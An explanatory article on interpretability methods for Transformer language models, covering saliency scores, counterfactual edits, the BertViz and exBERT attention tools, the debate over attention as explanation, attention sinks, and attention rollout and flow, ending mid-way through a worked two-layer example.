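# Counterfactual analysis and visualisation tools for understanding Transformer behaviour

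## What it means to ask which inputs influenced an output

Transformers are the neural networks used in current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A Transformer takes in text and produces an output, such as the next word or a label like "positive" for a film review. The output alone does not show which parts of the text led to it. There are two broad ways to find out. A saliency method scores each input word for its contribution to a particular output. Counterfactual analysis changes the text or something inside the model and compares the output before and after. Visualisation tools display the scores, the changes and the model's internal quantities so that people can compare them.

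Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argued that researchers should state a goal and a user before choosing an interpretability method. They recommended saliency methods for a model developer who wants to know which input words mattered most to one prediction. For other goals, they thought other methods might fit better, such as counterfactual analysis with the help of visual tools. Saliency scores and counterfactual tests can disagree about the same word in the same sentence without either being wrong, because they compute different things.

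### How a Transformer turns text into an output

A language model's input and output are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how GPT-type models predict text one token at a time. The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a vector (list of numbers) learned for that token during training. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Each block adds its results to the vectors already at those positions. After the top layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a matrix to get a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities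 that sum to one.

The attention block consists of several attention heads that run side by side, each with its own learned matrices. A head multiplies each token's vector by three of these matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it may draw on, divides each product by a constant, and passes the results through softmax. This gives a set of shares that sum to one: the attention weights. The head then adds up the values in those proportions. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer, wrote the operation for all tokens at once as

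$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. If one token's query has scaled products of 2, 1 and 0 with three keys, softmax gives attention weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ offsets the effect of vector length. When the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large products push softmax into a range where its gradients almost vanish.

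The original Transformer had two halves of six layers each, with eight heads in every attention block. BERT-Large, a 2018 Transformer that reads a whole text at once, has 24 layers of 16 heads, so it produces 384 attention patterns for each input (Vig, 2019, *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*). Researchers dispute whether attention weights can measure influence, though they look suited to it because every head gives one weight to each token. An attention weight describes one step in one head, whereas a saliency score is meant to cover the whole path from the input words to the output.

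### Four formulas for scoring the input

Let $x=(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ be the embeddings of the $n$ input tokens, and let $f(x)$ be the model's score for one output, usually the probability or logit of a label or next token. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes the current form of the task as giving each input position one score for a single prediction, with a sign if the method distinguishes tokens that raised the prediction from those that lowered it. Four methods illustrate how these scores differ.

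The simplest takes the gradient of the output with respect to the token's embedding, and then the length of that gradient:

$$\lVert \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \rVert_2$$

The gradient holds the rates at which $f$ changes when the entries of $x_i$ change by a tiny amount and all other tokens stay fixed. Gradient×input multiplies these rates by the embedding that is actually there, which also gives the score a sign:

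$$\nabla_{x_i} f(x)\cdot x_i$$

Both scores fail where the function has gone flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a one-variable example. Let $f$ rise from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stay at 1 from there on. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the whole difference between 0 and 1 is due to $x$. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $b$ that stands for the absence of any signal and averages the gradient along the straight line from $b$ to $x$:

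$$(x_i-b_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with $b=0$, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the right total. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at points along the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough. For text, they used an all-zero embedding as the baseline. No real text corresponds to it, but they defended the choice by arguing that training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors.

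Integrated gradients satisfy completeness, meaning that the scores of all tokens add up to $f(x)-f(b)$. Completeness doesn't determine how that total is divided among the tokens. For the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give the entire score to $x_1$. The Shapley method, which averages over every order of switching the inputs on, gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

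Occlusion works without gradients. It blanks one token and records the loss in the output:

$$f(x)-f(x_{x_i=0})$$

Here $x_{x_i=0}$ is the input with the embedding of token $i$ set to zero. Some researchers delete the word instead. A text of $n$ tokens requires $n+1$ runs of the model, whereas the plain gradient requires one forward and one backward pass. The blanked text may also be unlike anything in the training data.

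### Sensitivity and saliency

Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity, which is how much a change in the input would change the output, from saliency, which is how much the actual input contributed to the output. People often call both by the same name. By these definitions, gradient×input and integrated gradients measure saliency, while the plain gradient measures sensitivity, even though the first "saliency maps" for images consisted of gradients.

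Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrated the difference with money. Suppose that the capital after ten years is

$$C = 1.05\,A + 10\,B$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sums put into two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so anyone with a dollar to spare should put it into B. Now suppose that the investor had put 100,000 dollars into A and 1,000 into B. The final capital is 115,000 dollars, of which A supplied 105,000 and B 10,000. The ranking has reversed. A gradient answers the investor who wonders where to put the next dollar, and gradient×input answers the one who wonders where the money came from.

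In "The plot is fine", the word "fine" may add almost nothing to a classifier's score, even though the score would react strongly to any change at that position. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) gives a proof that no saliency map can capture both a word's contribution to the score and the score's sensitivity to changes in that word, even when both notions are weakened.

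For a linear model such as the investment formula, gradient×input, integrated gradients and occlusion all give identical scores. Ancona and colleagues used a test they named Sensitivity-n to examine how such methods behave on nonlinear models. A method passes for a given $n$ if, for every set of $n$ input features, the sum of their scores equals the change in output from removing the whole set. Occlusion passes by construction for sets of one, and integrated gradients passes for the set of all features. None of the methods they studied passes for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly, because a single score per feature can't record how features act together.

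### Two uses of the word "counterfactual"

In this field, a counterfactual is a changed version of an input or internal state, used to show what the model would have done instead. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the idea to the philosopher David Hume, who in 1748 described a cause as something without which the effect would never have existed. David Lewis formalised it in 1973, defining an event E as causally dependent on C if E would have occurred given C and would not have occurred without it. Work on language models uses the word in two ways.

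Sometimes the researcher chooses the edit and measures its effect. If $x$ is the original text and $x'$ the edited one, the effect is

$$f(x')-f(x)$$

The edit may be a deletion, a swap of one name for another, or a new sentence. It may also be an intervention, which changes an internal state while the model runs, for example by setting the output of an attention head to a chosen value.

In other work the desired outcome comes first, and the researcher or a program searches for the edit. The counterfactual is then the smallest change that gives a different output:

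$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x'} d(x,x') \quad \text{such that the output for } x' \text{ differs from the output for } x$$

where $d$ measures the size of an edit, for instance by the number of words changed. Mueller notes that some authors reserve "counterfactual" for inputs with a different answer. He finds this too narrow, since a changed internal state can also reveal a cause.

Saliency methods are closer to counterfactual analysis than their formulas suggest. An occlusion score is the effect of removing a single token, with the sign reversed. Integrated gradients also involve a comparison with a counterfactual, the baseline, which Sundararajan and colleagues justified by observing that people assign blame to a cause by considering its absence. The approaches differ in how freely the edit can be chosen, since occlusion only removes each token in turn.

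### A review with two sufficient words

Suppose a classifier gives a review a score $f$ of 1 ("positive") if it contains "great" or "superb", and 0 ("not positive") otherwise. The classifier's input is the review "A great story with a superb cast."

Removing either "great" or "superb" leaves the other word in the review, so the score stays at 1. Occlusion therefore gives both words a score of zero, the same as "story" and "cast". Removing both words lowers the score to 0, an effect of −1. The smallest set of deletions that changes the label consists of those two words.

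The gradient methods need a score that varies continuously. Let $g$ and $s$ represent the presence of "great" and "superb", each ranging from 0 to 1, and let $f=\min(1,\,g+s)$. This agrees with the original rule whenever $g$ and $s$ are 0 or 1. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a small network with the same behaviour to show a weakness of both occlusion and gradients. With both words present, $g+s$ is 2 and the score is at its maximum of 1, so a small change in either $g$ or $s$ doesn't affect it. The gradient and gradient×input are therefore zero for both words.

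Integrated gradients start from a baseline with neither word and raise $g$ and $s$ together. The score rises until both reach ½ and then stays flat. The gradient for each word is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the rest, so each word gets an attribution of ½. The attributions add up to 1, the difference in score between the review and the baseline.

Integrated gradients improves the ranking of words, since "great" and "superb" now rank above "story" and "cast". But quite different rules give "great" and "superb" the same score of one half each. The table shows the scores that the two words receive in the review under the original rule, a rule in which each word adds half a point, and a rule in which the classifier needs both words.

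| Rule | Gradient, gradient×input | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough: min(1, g + s) | 0 | ½ | 0 | −1 |
| Each word adds half: (g + s)/2 | ½ | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| Both words are necessary: g × s | 1 | ½ | 1 | −1 |

A user cannot tell from integrated gradients alone whether losing one word would matter. Occlusion does distinguish the three rules, but a user could wrongly conclude from its zeros in the top row that those tokens have no influence. Ferrando and colleagues state the general principle that a token has no influence if removing it does not change the probability. This principle fails whenever another token is sufficient by itself.

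Philosophers call the situation overdetermination. Mueller retells their standard case, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. If either child had not thrown, the bottle would still have broken, so by the simple counterfactual test neither rock broke it. One solution is to remove inputs in groups, but the number of groups grows fast. A review of 20 words has 190 pairs of words and more than a million possible subsets. Mueller also recommends testing parts of a model in both directions, by switching them on where they were off as well as off where they were on. For the review, this means adding "great" to a text that contains neither word. This single edit raises the score from 0 to 1 and reveals the influence that deletion had hidden.

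How often this matters in practice is less clear. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination among the components of a large language model. He expected several causes of one effect to add up more often, which would leave each cause detectable. But redundancy seems hard to avoid in the input. For example, people who liked a film tend to say so more than once.

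### What the user wants to know

The right method for the review depends on the purpose, and four purposes recur in work on Transformers.

- A developer may want to rank the input words for one prediction. Saliency methods exist for this. The choice among them still matters: Ancona and colleagues found occlusion better at picking out the few most important features and integrated gradients better at capturing features that act together.
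- Someone may want to test a hypothesis about the model. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that it treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. The scores raised the suspicion. A direct test would put another name in place of "charles", leave the rest of the question alone, and compute $f(x')-f(x)$.
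- A user may want to know what would change the output. For the review, the answer is the removal of two particular words together, and neither a pair of zeros nor a pair of halves contains it. Gradients do indicate in which direction a tiny change would move the score, but a writer can only exchange whole words, so this goal calls for a search over edits.
- A researcher may want to locate where in the model an effect arises. A score for each input word says nothing about which of BERT-Large's 384 heads carried the information. Ferrando and colleagues accordingly treat the attribution of outputs to model components as a separate family of methods, and interventions on internal states belong there.

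Bastings and Filippova claimed only that saliency ranks the input tokens. They wrote that per-token scores are an explanation only in a very narrow sense, and that the input tokens alone can hardly account for a deep non-linear model's prediction.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Whatever the goal, users can judge an explanation by two standards. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. An explanation can have one without the other. If a classifier responded to the exclamation mark at the end of a review, a map that highlighted "great" would look sensible to readers but be wrong about the model. The paper warns that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when legal consequences depend on it.

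Plausibility is the easier of the two to measure. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers compare the words that a method highlights with those that human annotators marked, or they ask people. Neither procedure tests the model. Ancona and colleagues encountered this problem in a network that recognises handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, and the map was less scattered than the one from occlusion. An observer might well prefer it, since an empty middle is a good clue to a zero. The researchers then removed pixels one at a time in order of each map's scores. At first the output changed faster with the occlusion ranking. After about 20 pixels, the integrated gradients ranking had the greater effect, which fits the idea that many white pixels mattered together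 but few mattered individually.

That experiment is itself a counterfactual test, a common way to assess faithfulness. Another check is to scramble the model's weights. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that a method explains nothing about the trained model if it gives the same explanation for the scrambled one. No check observes the model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the available measures as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can vary across tasks and models, and it calls validating faithfulness an open problem.

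For the review, the choice of proxy can determine which attribution method is marked down. Removing any one word leaves the score unchanged, so a test that removes words one at a time will penalise integrated gradients for giving any credit to "great" and "superb". But removing both words together changes the label, so a test that does this will penalise occlusion for giving them scores of zero.

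## BertViz and exBERT: viewing attention while changing the input

Unlike a saliency score, each attention weight belongs to one head in one layer of the model. BertViz and exBERT, two tools from 2019, let users inspect these weights, edit the input text and see how the weights change. As first released, neither tool let users alter a head's output, so users could see that a head behaved differently on two inputs but not whether it affected the model's output.

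### The three views of BertViz

Vig built BertViz by adapting an earlier visualiser by Llion Jones to BERT and to GPT-2, a 2019 model in which each token can draw on, or "attend to", only itself and the tokens before it. The *attention-head view* shows the tokens of a text in two columns, with lines from each token on the left to the tokens on the right that it attends to. The colour of a line identifies the head and its thickness shows the attention weight. The user picks a layer and one or more heads, and can select a single token to see only its lines. When the input to BERT is a pair of sentences, the user can filter the view to show only the lines from one sentence to the other.

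For the text "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy", one GPT-2 head links each word to the word before it, and another spreads its attention about evenly over the earlier words. Vig also found heads that focused on list items, verbs or acronyms, and saw similar patterns in those heads on other texts.

The *model view* shows every head's attention for one text in a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each head. Each cell holds a thumbnail of the head's attention lines, so the user can scan the grid for shapes. Vig's example is paraphrase detection, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Heads that connect the two sentences have cross-hatched thumbnails, so they are easy to find and enlarge.

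The *neuron view* shows how each attention weight is computed. For a selected token, it displays the entries of the query and of every key, their elementwise products, the resulting dot products and the softmax output. Vig used it on a GPT-2 head whose attention weights decrease with distance. The queries were almost the same for every word except the first, so the pattern hardly depended on the text, and a few entries seemed to produce most of the decrease. Vig suggested that changing those entries might control how far back the head attends, but left this intervention for future work.

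### Swapping "She" for "He"

Vig's best-known example uses GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given the prompt "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She", the model continued with "said, 'I'm not sure what you're talking about.'" When Vig changed only "She" to "He", the continuation became "asked her if she ever had a heart attack."

Either pronoun could grammatically refer to either person, but the first continuation reads as the nurse's answer and the second as the doctor's question. In the attention-head view, Vig found a head in which "She" attends strongly to "nurse", while "He" attends more to "doctor". Vig took this as a sign that how the model resolves pronouns may encode gender bias, and proposed that the tool could help people find the source of such bias.

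Swapping the pronoun is a counterfactual test, and it shows that the pronoun changes the continuation, but it is a poor measure of how large the effect is. GPT-2 generated both texts by taking the most probable token at every step, so a small shift in probabilities could have been enough to start a different sentence. Comparing the probability of one fixed continuation after each pronoun would measure the size of the effect.

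The evidence about the head is weaker. The swap changed both the head's attention and the continuation, but the change in attention may not have caused the change in the continuation. Other heads may have carried the association between "nurse" and "She" to the output. Testing this requires changing the head while keeping the prompt fixed, as causal mediation analysis does. The evidence also comes from only one sentence pair. A head that linked "He" to the subject of the previous sentence and "She" to its object would have produced the same attention pattern. Exchanging "doctor" and "nurse" in the prompt would distinguish that explanation from a gender stereotype.

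A saliency method would be better for finding which words in the first prompt contributed most to the prediction of "said", but it would not show what the model writes after "He".

### exBERT and the masked word "escape"

In *EXBERT*, Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) praised BertViz for making attention easy to explore, but warned that attention patterns can mislead a user who doesn't know what the tokens' vectors contain. Their tool, exBERT, puts an attention display next to a search over vectors. The search relies on a reference text, in their case *The Wizard of Oz*, which they ran through BERT in advance. For each word, they stored BERT's vectors along with labels for its part of speech and grammatical role.

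The user types a sentence and masks a word, which replaces it with a special token that BERT learned to fill in during training. exBERT takes the vector at that position in a chosen layer, $u$, and compares it with each stored vector $v$ by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

exBERT then lists the 50 closest matches in their original sentences and summarises their labels in histograms. The mask token starts with the same embedding whichever word it hides. If its vector in a later layer resembles those of verbs, that information must have come from the rest of the sentence.

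Hoover and colleagues used the sentence "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city" and masked "escape". The matches changed from layer to layer:

- At layer 1 they were mostly punctuation marks and determiners such as "the", which are very common in any English text. The masked position gave its largest attention weight to itself. Hoover and colleagues saw no meaningful linguistic information in the vector yet.
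- At layer 5 some verbs appeared among the matches.
- At layer 6 verbs clearly dominated.
- In the layers after that, prepositions sometimes competed with verbs.
- At the final layer the matches were verbs again, and BERT's candidates for the gap included "pass", "mar", "see", "hear" and "breathe".

exBERT can also search by what the heads produce rather than by the token's whole vector. At layer 5, where the vector search still gave a mixed result, the search by heads already returned mostly verbs. In 18 of the 50 matches, the word receiving the most attention was the verb's direct object, as "din" is the object of "escape". No single head accounted for this. Hoover and colleagues tried the six heads with the most attention on "din", and the search mainly found objects of prepositions. Heads 6 and 9 together came closer to the direct-object pattern, although they also matched determiners.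 Only head 9 had been among the six. So choosing heads by the size of their attention weights was a poor guide to what they contributed.

A count of 18 in 50 is hard to judge without knowing how common direct objects are in the book. Similarity also shows only that a vector contains information. The verbs among BERT's candidates suggest that later layers used that information, but a proper test would change it and check whether the candidates changed.

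### Forming hypotheses about heads

For a later tool, *AttentionViz*, Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked five machine learning researchers what they wanted from such displays. One said that visualisation helps to formulate hypotheses to test. Another thought it could reveal a model "looking at the wrong thing, even if the result is correct." Yeh and colleagues observed that earlier tools generally show one text at a time, so an analyst has to check a pattern input by input. AttentionViz plots the queries and keys of many texts together, so that a query and a key placed close to each other tend to have a high attention weight.

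Counting over a large body of text is another way to check an impression. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, ran GPT-2 small on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. For each head they computed the share of all attention that went to a given part of speech:

$$P(\text{tag})=\frac{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{i,j}(x)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{pos}(x_j)=\text{tag}]}{\sum_{x}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{i,j}(x)}$$

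Here $\alpha_{i,j}(x)$ is the weight that token $i$ of sentence $x$ gives to token $j$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when token $j$ has the tag and 0 otherwise. Nouns received 43% of the attention in one head of layer 9, compared with an average of 21% across all heads. For 13 of the 16 parts of speech, at least one head gave that part of speech more than twice its average share of attention. The specialisation that people notice in single examples therefore also appears across many sentences.

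In their data, the head whose attention agreed most often with grammatical dependencies, in layer 4, attended to the previous token almost regardless of the text. It scored well because neighbouring words had a 42% chance of being grammatically related. Someone who saw only a few well-chosen sentences could have mistaken it for a head that tracks grammar.

Even a correct description of a head's attention may not help explain an output. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured a model's attention at the moment when it either obeyed or failed to obey an instruction not to use a certain word. In the group where most failures occurred, attention to the forbidden word in the instruction averaged 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, and attention to "Do not" averaged 0.006 in both. A user comparing the attention maps would see almost no difference between the two outcomes. The paper describes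 attention weights as a routing signal, not a direct indicator of which information the model uses.

### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers had begun to argue about this before exBERT appeared. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied mainly BiLSTMs, which are not Transformers. A BiLSTM reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a hidden state $h_t$ for each word. In their models a single attention layer then averages the states, and the classifier works from that average:

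$$\hat{y}=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_{t}\alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight of word $t$, $\theta$ holds learned weights and $\sigma$ turns the result into probabilities. People often displayed the $\alpha_t$ as a heatmap and read the darkest words as the reasons for the prediction.

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if that reading were right, attention should roughly agree with other measures of importance. They compared how the measures ranked words using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 on IMDB film reviews and about 0.1 on a task of telling hockey posts from baseball posts. Attention's agreement with the effect of leaving words out was similarly weak. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple network that processes each word separately, τ for the film reviews rose to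 about 0.65.

Jain and Wallace also expected different attention weights to give a different prediction. To test this, they intervened on the model by replacing only the weights and keeping the hidden states fixed. In one negative review, the original weights favoured "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time". They searched for alternatives and found a very different set of weights that favoured "was", but the model's score for the review was 0.01 with either set. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of only 0.006. They argued that "waste" and "was" could not both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either would mislead.

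This may happen because the hidden states share information. If they were all the same vector $h$, their weighted average would be $h$ for any weights that sum to one. Real states differ, but each can contain information from the whole sentence, so the state at "was" may already reflect "waste". Jain and Wallace suspected this too. One exception was predicting diabetes from hospital records, where a few telling words indicate the disease. Changing the weights often did change the prediction for patients whom the model classed as diabetic.

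Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to Jain and Wallace's replacement of the attention weights. Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, and no actual model had produced them, whereas a trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model. Wiegreffe and Pinter also held that attention offers *an* explanation, and that a second one doesn't make the first false.

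They proposed several checks, including retraining the model with all attention weights forced to be equal. On two news datasets this barely lowered the F1 score (a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1), for example from 0.964 to 0.960. Such datasets can't settle the question, because the classifier doesn't need attention on them. On the diabetes dataset, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

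They then trained a complete second model, the adversary, to imitate the predictions of the first with different attention. Its loss for each text was

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original model. TVD measures the difference between their predictions and KL the difference between their attention weights. A larger $\lambda$ rewards the adversary more for moving its attention away. On film reviews the adversary matched the original's predictions to within 0.014 on average, even though the attention had diverged by 0.405 on a scale that ends at about 0.69. Alternative weights therefore exist even under the stricter rules, although Wiegreffe and Pinter found that they were less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace.

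Finally, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights were useful to another model. They trained a simple classifier that sees each word without its context and made it use prescribed weights for the words. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the word weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Stanford film sentences | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
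| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The adversary's weights did much worse than the BiLSTM's on every dataset except anaemia, so normal training puts attention on words that are informative about the task. But such a word may not have driven the model's prediction on a given text, so the result supports attention more as a plausible explanation than as a faithful one. Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote that the adversaries should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention weights.

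It is uncertain how much of this applies to Transformers. The classifiers in the dispute had one attention layer above a BiLSTM, while even GPT-2 small has 144 heads in 12 layers. The task matters too. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the trained-adversary method failed to produce different attention weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Bastings and Filippova cite evidence that random weights hardly hurt text classification, but equal weights badly hurt machine translation.

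### Why Bastings and Filippova preferred saliency

Both sides of the dispute wanted to know which input words were responsible for a prediction. Bastings and Filippova thought they had overlooked an easier way to answer this, and recommend saliency methods to developers who ask the same question. They pointed out that by the time a model computes an attention weight, the vectors may already mix information from several words. This mixing happens before the attention layer in a BiLSTM and again in every layer of a Transformer, so a Transformer's layer 8 weight on the position of "nurse" applies to a vector that also contains information from other words.

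They also found it odd that researchers judged attention by its agreement with gradients, since a developer who trusts gradients could use them directly. Convenience was a weak reason to prefer attention, since a gradient also takes little compute and one line of code. They cited work in which saliency methods matched words better than attention did even in translation, where people first used attention maps to see which words correspond.

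This argument is persuasive for ranking input words, but it doesn't make saliency methods reliable, and Bastings and Filippova declined to endorse any particular one. They also considered the role of attention heads a legitimate research topic, and named BertViz and exBERT among the visual tools that might aid counterfactual analysis. The doctor and nurse prompts are an example of such analysis because they test what effect a different pronoun would have had and which heads respond to it.

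### Attention sinks

Users of attention maps face a further problem that hardly figured in the 2019 dispute. Vig and Belinkov found that on average 57% of attention in GPT-2 small went to the first token of the sentence, and in some heads over 97%. They called this null attention and excluded it from their analysis, because tokens seemed to attend to the first position when nothing else was relevant. Researchers now call such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of over 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives a large amount of attention but carries little content. In BERT, the sinks are typically the special tokens that mark the start of the input and the end of a sentence.

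A common explanation for heavy attention to the first token is that softmax makes a head's weights sum to one, so the weight must go somewhere even when no token is relevant. This does little harm if most of it goes to a token with a very small value vector. Suppose that a head gives 0.8 to the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and 0.2 to another token, whose value vector has length 5. The first contributes a vector of length 0.08 and the second a vector of length 1, so the thicker line on the map belongs to the token that contributes less. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's values are much smaller than those of other tokens.

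*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head attends to the marker at the start of the text. This marker has the smallest value vector, so attending to it changes almost nothing, and a line from this head to the first token means that the head is idle.

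Sinks become more common as models grow. Barbero and colleagues measured the share of heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. It was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. The largest model has 16,128 heads, so a grid like BertViz's model view would contain over 12,000 thumbnails dominated by lines to the first token.

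The identity of the first token may hardly matter. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) reports interventions on GPT-2 small, the model used in the doctor and nurse example. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position an average attention weight of 0.563. Setting the first token's embedding to zero left the weight almost unchanged, at 0.561. GPT-2 also adds a position vector to each token's embedding, and replacing the first position's vector with the second's reduced the weight to 0.017. In Vig's prompts the first token is "The", so a thick line to it would give no information about that word.

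Sinks can also occur away from the start of the input. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports them on language tags and punctuation in the translation model NLLB-200 and recommends filtering out such tokens before any analysis that uses attention weights. Ran-Milo and colleagues note that some architectures have weak sinks or none, and Su and colleagues describe designs that reduce them, for example with gates that can scale down a head's output. Users therefore have to check where the sinks are in each model.

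Filtering can also mislead. If a head gives 0.97 to the first token, 0.02 to "nurse" and 0.01 to "doctor", removing the first token and rescaling the rest produces weights of 0.67 and 0.33. The map then shows strong attention to "nurse", although the head is nearly idle. Vig and Belinkov avoided this in one of their measures by excluding any token that gave more than 90% of its attention to the first position. Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector before displaying it would also help, since idle heads would stay faint.

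A sink can be important to a model even though it has little content. Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through Gemma 7B's vectors when they had removed the start marker. They concluded that sinks keep tokens from mixing too much. In small models they trained with the marker always first, deleting it raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Occlusion by deletion would therefore rank the marker as very important in such a model, although the marker carries no information about what the text says.

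## Attention rollout and attention flow: tracing attention back to the input words

As Bastings and Filippova pointed out, an attention weight in a Transformer's upper layers applies to a mixture of many words. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two methods, attention rollout and attention flow, for working out what each mixture contains. Both start from the attention weights in a chosen layer and trace them back through the layers below to the input. They produce one score per input token, as a saliency map does.

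### Attention rollout

Let $W$ be the matrix of attention weights in one layer, averaged over the heads. Row $i$ holds the shares that token $i$ takes from every token. The step in which an attention block adds its result to the existing vectors is known as a residual connection. If $V_l$ holds the vectors at layer $l$, Abnar and Zuidema simplify the update to

$$V_{l+1}=V_l+WV_l=(W+I)V_l$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each row of $W$ sums to one, so each row of $W+I$ sums to two. Halving the matrix turns the rows back into shares:

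$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I$$

In this picture, every position keeps half of its old content and takes the other half from attention. Rollout treats the entries of $A$ as the proportions of information that pass from one layer to the next. If a position takes 0.3 from a position below, and that one took 0.4 from an input word, the path delivers 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of the word. Adding up all the paths between a top position and an input word amounts to multiplying the matrices:

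$$\tilde{A}=A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1$$

Row $i$ of $\tilde{A}$ gives the share of each input word in the final vector at position $i$, and the shares sum to one.

The derivation ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks, treats all heads in a layer alike, and fixes the split between old and new content at one half. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledged these simplifications and advised caution in interpreting the results. But their methods need only the attention weights, which any Transformer already computes.

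### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats each entry as the capacity of a pipe between two positions in adjacent layers. Whatever flows into an intermediate position must flow out of it. An input token's score is the largest amount that can flow to it from a position in the chosen layer, which a standard maximum-flow algorithm can compute.

In attention flow, a single path can carry as much as its narrowest pipe allows, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. Adding up these amounts across all paths doesn't generally give the total flow, because two paths may share a pipe and together exceed its capacity.

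Attention flow takes much more computation than attention rollout. For a model with $d$ layers and a text of $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give the computational complexity as $O(d\,n^2)$ for rollout and $O(d^2n^4)$ for flow. Doubling the length of the text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. With 12 layers and 500 tokens, $d\,n^2$ is three million and $d^2n^4$ is nine trillion.

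### Two tokens and two layers

Take a text of two tokens and a model of two layers, with these matrices after the residual connection:

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix}\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.3\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

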